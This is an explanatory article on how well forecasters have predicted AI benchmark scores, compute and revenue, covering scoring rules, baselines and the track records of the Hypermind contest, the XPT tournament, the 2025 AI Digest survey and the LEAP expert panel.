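# How well forecasters have predicted AI benchmark scores compared with aggregate trends

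## What is forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecasting AI progress means recording predictions of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or how much computing power will go into building them. The forecasters include volunteers on prediction websites, invited experts and the companies that train the models. In an early example from 2019, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, on AI test scores, computing hardware, counts of research papers and economic indicators (Open Philanthropy, 2023). When the date of a forecast arrives, someone compares the forecast with what happened, which forecasters call resolution.

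Many people believe that broad trends in AI are easier to forecast than the result on any one test. To check this, we first need to decide which of several meanings of "broad" to use. We also need to compare errors of different kinds, and there is no obvious way to compare a miss of ten percentage points with a miss of a factor of ten.

### From a single milestone to training compute

The narrowest forecasts concern a milestone, an event that either happens or does not. In January 2026 the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to solve the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Milestones are often less clear-cut than they sound. Cotra also expected AI to remain unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In *Hurtling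 through 2026* (2026), she recalls deciding that this forecast had failed, amid news of AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, and then finding the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage solved. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Forecasters are usually asked to predict the state of the art on a given date, meaning the best score any system has achieved by then. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports on a survey in which several hundred people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. A system's score can depend on who runs the test. OpenAI measured about 25% for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Epoch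 AI measured closer to 19%.

A single score can combine several benchmarks from one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives such scores for software engineering and mathematics. A forecaster could therefore predict the best combined mathematics score, which depends less on the quirks of any one test.

A combined index does the same across fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Different models have taken different tests, so a plain average would mislead. The solution in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

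expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers together from the available scores, then sets the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Cotra's January forecast was that the top score would go from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026.

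The time horizon is also a broad measure of capability, but its unit is human working time. The evaluation organisation METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and sets AI systems the same tasks. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve for each system relating its chance of success to the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. A two-hour horizon does not mean the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also specific to software work, and METR (2026) puts horizons for visual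 computer use 40 to 100 times lower. A typical forecast at this level is Cotra's median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026.

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model, the data or the computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the one that the company used to forecast GPT-4's loss:

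L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C stands for training compute, and c for the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* is a question about whether anyone will reach 10^27, twice that figure, before June 2027. Compute is the broadest of these quantities, but it is an input, so even a perfect compute forecast would not show what the model can do. Compute outcomes are also often estimates, since developers may keep the number secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. RAND resolves its question with a developer's statement if there is one, and with Epoch AI's estimate otherwise.

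### The whole field or one planned model

Two forecasts of the same benchmark can require predicting different things. The statistician and AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best accuracy that any system would reach on MATH, a set of contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters had to guess which models would exist, which techniques would work, and whether anyone would run the test and publish the result. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) points out that the 2023 record on MATH required both that GPT-4 exist and that a team train it further on mathematics. He did not think it obvious, even in hindsight, that both would happen.

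A lab that forecasts its own next model already knows the model's design, data and compute budget. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results from that run. It used a formula fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. More recently, Marin, an open model-building project, registered a loss forecast for its largest run in advance, based on 300 times less compute, according to the model card for its *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

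Forecasts like these are conditional on the lab training a particular design, on particular data, at a particular scale. A lab can make them accurately without knowing what a competitor will release around the same time, so a good record on planned models is weak evidence about anyone's ability to predict results across the field.

### Numbers, probabilities and distributions

The simplest forecast is a single number, usually a median, which is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. Surveys often publish only this number. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group forecast is the median of the individual medians, which leaves out how unsure each person was.

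Forecasters can instead give the probability of an event, as in RAND's compute question, or a full distribution over the possible values, as in Metaculus' *Maximum compute used in AI training*. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* also produces a distribution. In one snapshot, traders put 29% on a score between 170 and 175 and 7% on 185 or more. Forecasters can also predict when AI will reach a given level. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants gave the year in which AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the longest 80% horizon they expected by the end of 2026.

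To see how scoring works, suppose the best score on a benchmark is 30% in January, up from 15% a year earlier. A forecaster gives December's best score a 20% chance of falling between 30% and 40%, a 40% chance of 40% to 50%, a 30% chance of 50% to 60%, and a 10% chance of 60% to 100%, with the probability spread evenly within each band. Her median forecast is 47.5%. The best score in December turns out to be 56%.

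The **outcome percentile** is the share of her probability that lay below the true value, here 20 + 40 + six-tenths of 30, or 78. A single percentile is weak evidence about her calibration, since outcomes should land above the 78th percentile about one time in five. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near the top, she keeps underestimating, and if they bunch in the middle, her distributions are too wide. Open Philanthropy ran this test on the Metaculus forecasts, after reversing the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

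The test works best on independent questions, but AI benchmark scores are not independent because one strong new model raises many of them at once. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposes weighting each question in a group of N logically related ones by log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so six such questions count as about 2.4. The formula is a rule of thumb, but it is useful for avoiding the mistake of treating five benchmark forecasts for the same December as five separate trials.

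The **Brier score** for a forecast of an event is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Our forecaster gave a 40% chance to a benchmark score of 50 or more. That happened, so her Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, which is worse than if she had said 50%, even though her distribution as a whole was respectable.

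The **log score** is ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to what actually occurred. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. On the same event she gets ln(0.4) = −0.92, against −0.69 for the coin-flipper. For a full distribution the formula uses the density at the true value. She put 30% on a band ten points wide, or 0.03 per point, which gives ln(0.03) = −3.51. A flat distribution from 0 to 100 has a density of 0.01 and scores −4.61, so she beat it by 1.10. (Training loss is this same score with the sign reversed, applied to a model's guesses about the next token.)

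Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why these formulas are not simpler. If a forecaster's score were just the probability she gave to the correct answer, she could score better by exaggerating. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, she would average 0.72 by honestly saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is also proper, but the log score penalizes overconfidence much more. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

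Scores also depend on which forecasts are counted. Metaculus averages a member's score over the whole time a question is open, while Open Philanthropy used the forecast that stood when each question closed. The later forecast draws on more information, so the two kinds of record are not interchangeable.

### Two baselines to beat

A flat distribution is a feeble opponent. Two others are more demanding, and both are free.

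One baseline is "no change", which predicts that the value on the target date will equal today's value. In the invented example, it predicts 30% and misses by 26 points, while the forecaster misses by 8.5. Since the best score on a fixed benchmark cannot fall, anyone who expects progress should beat this baseline, but its error shows how much change there was to predict.

The other is trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change. The benchmark gained 15 points last year, so another 15 gives 45%, a miss of 11, and the forecaster is again narrowly closer. But the score also doubled last year, and another doubling gives 60%, a miss of only 4, which is closer than her forecast. An S-shaped curve, which levels off as it approaches 100%, gives 51%. The trend forecast therefore depends on the choice of curve, and someone who chooses it after seeing the result can make almost any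 forecaster look good or bad.

Cotra noted in January that the ECI had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Adding that to 154 gives 169.5, so her forecast of 169 was close to pure extrapolation. Her time-horizon forecast was bolder. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps faster since 2024. The leading model when Cotra made her forecast had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Growth at the seven-month rate would bring that to about 16 hours a year later, compared with her median forecast of 24 hours.

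### Errors in different units

If one forecaster misses a benchmark score by 20 points and another misses training compute by a factor of three, we can't tell from the raw errors who did worse.

Even within one level, a unit does not always represent the same amount. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that scoring six out of ten when someone else scores four does not make a person 50% better at mathematics. An index does not solve this problem. Its scale is a convention, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that index values are not linearly related to benchmark accuracy. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have different slopes. As the index rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A 10-point index error over this range therefore corresponds to an error of 20 percentage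 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

Forecast errors are most misleading for loss, because they look so small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.70 is irreducible, and the exponent b is −0.05. A forecast of 1.98 is off by only 1%, but under that formula the lab would need about four times the compute to lower the loss from 2.00 to 1.98.

Forecasts at every level can be scored by the outcome's percentile, the direction of the error, and the size of the error relative to each baseline's. The percentile has no units, but it can be calculated only if the forecaster gave a distribution. The direction of the error shows whether progress was faster or slower than expected, and a run of errors in one direction is a bias. The forecast's error divided by a baseline's error also has no units. In the invented example, this ratio is 0.33 for the "no change" baseline and 0.77 for the straight-line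 trend.

The last way to score a forecast is by how early or late it was. If a forecaster predicts a value for December and it is reached in September, the forecast was three months too slow, whatever the quantity. If nobody recorded when the value was reached, dividing the error by the earlier rate of progress gives a rough estimate of the error in time. Epoch AI puts that rate at a factor of five a year since 2020 for compute, and at 14 points a year recently for the best ECI score.

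| Quantity | Rate of progress | Size of miss | Miss in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | ×5 a year | factor of 10 | 17 |
| 50% time horizon | doubles every 7 months | factor of 2 | 7 |
| ECI | 14 points a year | 5 points | 4 |
| Invented benchmark | 15 points a year | 8.5 points | 7 |

The substitute can be very inaccurate when the pace changes. The invented benchmark gained 26 points during the forecast year, not 15. If it rose evenly, it passed the forecaster's 47.5 in early September, so her forecast was four months too slow instead of seven.

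A forecast cannot be scored more precisely than the result it predicts was measured. In January 2026, METR estimated that its time horizons had historically been uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction, and by more for the newest models. At the seven-month doubling rate, a factor of two equals seven months of progress, so a forecast that missed a reported horizon by half a year may still have been right about the true one.

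## How did forecasts of benchmark scores made in 2021 and 2022 turn out?

### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt ran his contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. In August 2021, between 60 and 70 people predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025, giving a full distribution each time. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, is the share of small images that a system labels correctly even after an attacker has altered them to fool it. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. (Two further questions concerned computing power.)

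In 2021, there was little reason to expect models to do well on MATH soon. The best system solved 6.9% of the problems, while computer science undergraduates had solved between 40% and 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and thought that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models. At least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. MMLU looked easier, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had already scored 44% on it, where guessing gives about 25% and an expert in each subject would get about 90%.

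| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's 90% intervals. The two vision results were inside theirs, though some way from the middle. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would see two or more results outside its 90% intervals only about one time in twenty. Steinhardt found the pattern of the errors worrying as well as their size, because systems fell short of the forecast only on the benchmark that measures a safety property, resistance to attack.

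The MATH error looks even larger when measured in time. The same forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the score reached in June 2022 was roughly what they had predicted for the spring of 2025. They were forecasting ten months ahead, and the score came almost three years earlier than they expected.

The score came from Minerva, a model Google made by further training PaLM, a large language model, on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva writes out its working before it answers. It also attempts each problem many times and gives the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 percentage points. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been a slight overestimate.

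That accident of timing makes the 37.6-point error a poor measure of the forecasters' skill. It is harder to excuse them for thinking it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%. They had reason to be very uncertain, because few people had yet tried to build a system that was good at MATH, and scores on another benchmark had already jumped by a similar amount. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

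The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to only about $80 per person for each benchmark over four years. The prizes were smallest for 2022, averaging roughly $8 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also capped the width of the distributions forecasters could enter, which would make any crowd look overconfident. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the cap at the time. But his MATH forecast had not reached it, and he thought it 90% likely that the outcome would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. On MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the outcome inside his 90% interval.

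Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast without these problems. He paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with software that had no cap. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Low pay and clumsy software may therefore explain some of the MMLU miss, but not the MATH miss.

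There is also little sign that specialists forecast more accurately. When the crowd's forecasts first arrived, Steinhardt was startled that they predicted a MATH score above 50% by 2025, and Lifland also thought the crowd too optimistic. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even less progress than he did. This is only an impression, because Cotra and Piper looked for advance predictions by other researchers and found none.

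### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts, with his reasons, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. They came from a one-hour exercise in which he and his research group approached each benchmark in more than one way.

For MATH, the group first extrapolated the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would give 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big gain, so Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which gives 71%. The group then listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated the gain from each. This suggested a gain of about 21 points, which again gives 71%, if a large organisation made the attempt. Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. His first median forecast was 71%, and he raised it to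 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%.

For MMLU he noticed that the ingredients of a higher score already existed. Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, held the record of 67.5%. But Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, scoring 75.0% on them against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that combined the strengths of both would gain

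(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points

and reach 74.2%. The Hypermind crowd's median for the following June was 72.5%, lower than this combination of two existing models. Steinhardt remarked in public that it seemed too low, about a month before Hypermind stopped taking forecasts.

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
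| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | about 82% |
| Straight-line trend | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH outcome fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU outcome fell at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he judged that Metaculus did slightly better than he did, because it was a little more optimistic and his larger error was underestimating the MMLU score. Hypermind did well on MATH, where its distribution was narrower but still contained the outcome. On MMLU, the outcome was far outside Hypermind's distribution for the second year in a row.

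Steinhardt's errors were about a fifth as large as those from assuming that scores would not change. On MATH, his allowance for a slowdown made his forecast more accurate than a straight-line trend, with an error of 3.4 points rather than 15.5. On MMLU, a straight line rising 1.2 points a month was as accurate as his forecast. Choosing that rate took judgement, because the recent pace ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 points a month depending on the starting point.

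Two good forecasts are a short track record, and these two were not independent, because GPT-4 produced both of the 2023 results. The same caution applies to Hypermind, which had one bad miss and one good forecast that year.

Commenters on *AI forecasting two years in* suggested reasons for Hypermind's poor forecasts. One wondered whether the crowd forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated. Old entries cannot fully explain the errors, because the crowd's median for MATH in 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1% by July 2022, so many people had updated their forecasts on that question. Another commenter, who had taken part, thought that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI than those elsewhere and that seeing the current score on the site led them to forecast too low. The same person had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before it became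 public.

### Were Steinhardt's reasons right?

A forecast can be close to the outcome by luck, but Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could check each one. An OpenAI team set the 2023 record on MATH by fine-tuning GPT-4 (training the finished model further) on mathematical material.

Steinhardt had expected the largest gain to come from replacing Minerva's majority vote with a better way of choosing among answers. He could easily imagine a gain of 8 points and thought up to 25 were possible. The OpenAI team found a method that raised the score by about 10 points, but it relied on training data that the question's rules did not allow, so the gain did not count toward the official score. Steinhardt had also expected about 5 points from training on more mathematics. The team trained on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion, and he estimates that using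 less lowered the score by a point.

Other gains filled the gap. He attributes about 11 points to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. He had allowed for a gain of about 6 points if such a model appeared, partly because he forgot that larger models usually learn from more data too. He attributes another 8 points to the team training GPT-4 to write out its solutions step by step. He had predicted a gain of 3 to 5 points, or at most 10, from better step-by-step reasoning, but he expected this to come from better prompts rather than further training.

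These are his rough guesses, and they account for 18 of the 19 points gained. He rated his reasoning as "good but not great", which seems fair. He had named most of the factors that mattered, but his forecast came within four points of the outcome partly because his errors cancelled out. His probability distribution held up better than his explanation. If the rules had allowed the better selection method, the record would have been close to 80%, about the 68th percentile of his forecast, and he would still have looked well calibrated.

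His reasons for MMLU were more accurate. He had said the gains would come from general improvements in language models, and they did, since GPT-4 set the record without fine-tuning for the test. He had also allowed for better prompting and for models that look up information, but neither contributed to the record score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger group made AI forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They predicted near-term events and long-run threats to humanity, and tried to change one another's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months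 of discussion changed neither group's views much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI test results. Three were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a benchmark of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

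| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read the first three rows as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, the scores fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' predictions, and the 79th, 75th and 57th of the experts'. None of the experts' percentiles would be unusual on its own, and their QuALITY forecast was nearly right. But every score was above both groups' medians.

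The forecasters' worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results. According to an OpenAI researcher's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the company's model worked under the same conditions as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. The superforecasters had put the chance of gold by then at about one in 43, and the experts at about one in 12.

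The superforecasters' low forecasts for MATH are partly excusable because Minerva appeared close to the deadline for the tournament's first round of forecasts. Anyone who had not heard of it would have believed that the record on MATH was still 7%. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score. The experts' forecasts were much higher, but perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

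The excuse does not apply to the final round, for which the typical forecast dates from October. By then at least one participant was citing the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", and the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts considerably, though seemingly not by enough. In August 2023, before the questions resolved, Steinhardt compared the final forecasts with Metaculus's predictions for 2024 at the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. If the forecasts were well calibrated, these chances should average about 5%.

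Before this comparison, Steinhardt believed that experts underestimated AI progress more than professional forecasters did, but afterward he believed the reverse. He suggested that his earlier view rested on casual hallway remarks, and that experts do better when they have to write down numbers and can win a little money. Experts who volunteer their forecasts may also be unusually good at forecasting.

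The gap between experts and superforecasters is based on only four related questions, which by Metaculus' rule of thumb count as fewer than two independent ones. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

### Would a simple rule have done better?

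The Institute also scored two rules that require no expertise, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Over the 38 questions, individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend.

We can learn little about AI from this result, because the 38 questions ranged from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

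Predicting no change would have done terribly on the AI questions and would have ruled out an Olympiad gold. By June 2023 the best scores on MATH and MMLU were already 19 points higher than a year earlier. In Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a simple model of how records improve also beat a constant prediction on machine-learning benchmarks, although there was too little data to establish the exact pattern of improvement.

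Trend extrapolation is a stronger alternative to human forecasts, but someone has to choose the trend. At the pace Steinhardt measured in July 2022, the best score on MATH would have reached 100% before the end of 2023, so any forecast for 2024 had to assume slower progress. He guessed that progress would continue at 60% of that pace, which implies a score of about 92% in June 2024. The XPT experts' median forecast was 80%. The Olympiad question was about a single event, and there was no comparable series of scores to extrapolate.

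## How accurate have benchmark forecasts been in 2025 and 2026?

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey run by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, with members of the AI Futures Project. The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, to a mailing list and through their own networks, so most respondents probably already followed AI closely (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

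The organisers chose five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, RE-Bench, Cybench and OSWorld. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has about 360 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The organisers also asked for forecasts of the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

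| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error ÷ "no change" error | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 | 77% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 | 58% |

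These benchmark forecasts were much better than Hypermind's in 2021. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast had less than half the error of a forecast of no change. Respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. More than a third of them gave 80% intervals, and on average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those intervals contained the outcome. (For OSWorld, Epoch AI may have calculated this share from an outcome of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.) But the five questions are closely related, and by Metaculus' rule of thumb they count as only about two independent ones.

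Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer Claude and GPT models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores don't measure quite the same thing.

### Cybench, SWE-bench and a lucky median

The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI infers two mistakes from the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some argued that the tasks were hard but didn't look at how fast scores had been rising. Many also expected labs to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench may be useful for cyberattacks and would attract scrutiny. Considering this was reasonable, because an unpublished score could not count, but they overestimated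 the labs' reluctance.

The organisers also contributed to the error by telling respondents that the best score was 35%. They were unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, with a median forecast of 88%. They argued that reasoning models are well suited to coding problems, that labs work specifically to raise their scores on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and is puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%. One clue is that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required a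 single model to do about as well as all of them combined.

Some respondents reasoned from a score that didn't count under the survey's rules, which may also have contributed to the error here. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. But o3 had five attempts at each problem, and the survey allowed only one. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%.

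The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but only because two groups made opposite errors. OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was roughly 10%, which o3 had passed before 2025 began. The median forecast made afterward was roughly 50%, about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after. With a different mix of early and late answers, the overall median could have been well above or below 40%.

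### The same forecasters on revenue

Revenue was almost double the respondents' median forecast, and by the measure in the table they did worse on it than on any of the benchmarks. Revenue is far broader than a test score because it depends on what customers will pay for across many products and companies, so this result suggests that breadth alone does not make a quantity easy to forecast.

Epoch AI finds little sign that people misread "annualised" revenue as total revenue for 2025. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. An outdated starting value distorted the forecasts more. The $4.7 billion starting value included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion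 gives only $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

Extrapolating the revenue figures that the organisers supplied would have given a more accurate forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion in the eight months to August 2024. Sixteen more months of growth at the same percentage rate gives $18.2 billion, more than the respondents expected from all three companies combined. Anthropic's revenue was on course to grow tenfold in the 15 months to the end of 2024, and another year at that pace gives $6.3 billion. Together, these projections come to about $25 billion, which would have cut the error by more than half. However, this trend was chosen in hindsight, and a different period could have given a lower forecast, since OpenAI's revenue had grown by only $0.2 billion between June and August.

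The revenue forecast looks less exceptional when its error is measured in time. If revenue grew at a constant rate from $6.4 billion, it passed $16 billion in early August 2025, about five months sooner than expected. If the best Cybench score rose evenly from its true starting point of 45%, it passed 62% in mid-June, more than six months sooner than expected. So the revenue forecast was clearly worse than most of the benchmark forecasts, but whether it was the worst depends on how error is measured.

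The respondents overestimated at least one of AI's effects on the world. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls, but only about 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%. A forecast of no change would have been far more accurate. Their forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings had mixed results. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less accurately than benchmark scores partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low.

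### What a panel of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a longer project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer a monthly survey. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. The institute says 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

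In the first survey, panellists forecast the best FrontierMath score, excluding Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems that Epoch AI was then adding. The survey listed the current best score as 19%, measured in April 2025.

| Median forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected the benchmark to be saturated by the end of 2030. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones. The Institute set the threshold at 90%.

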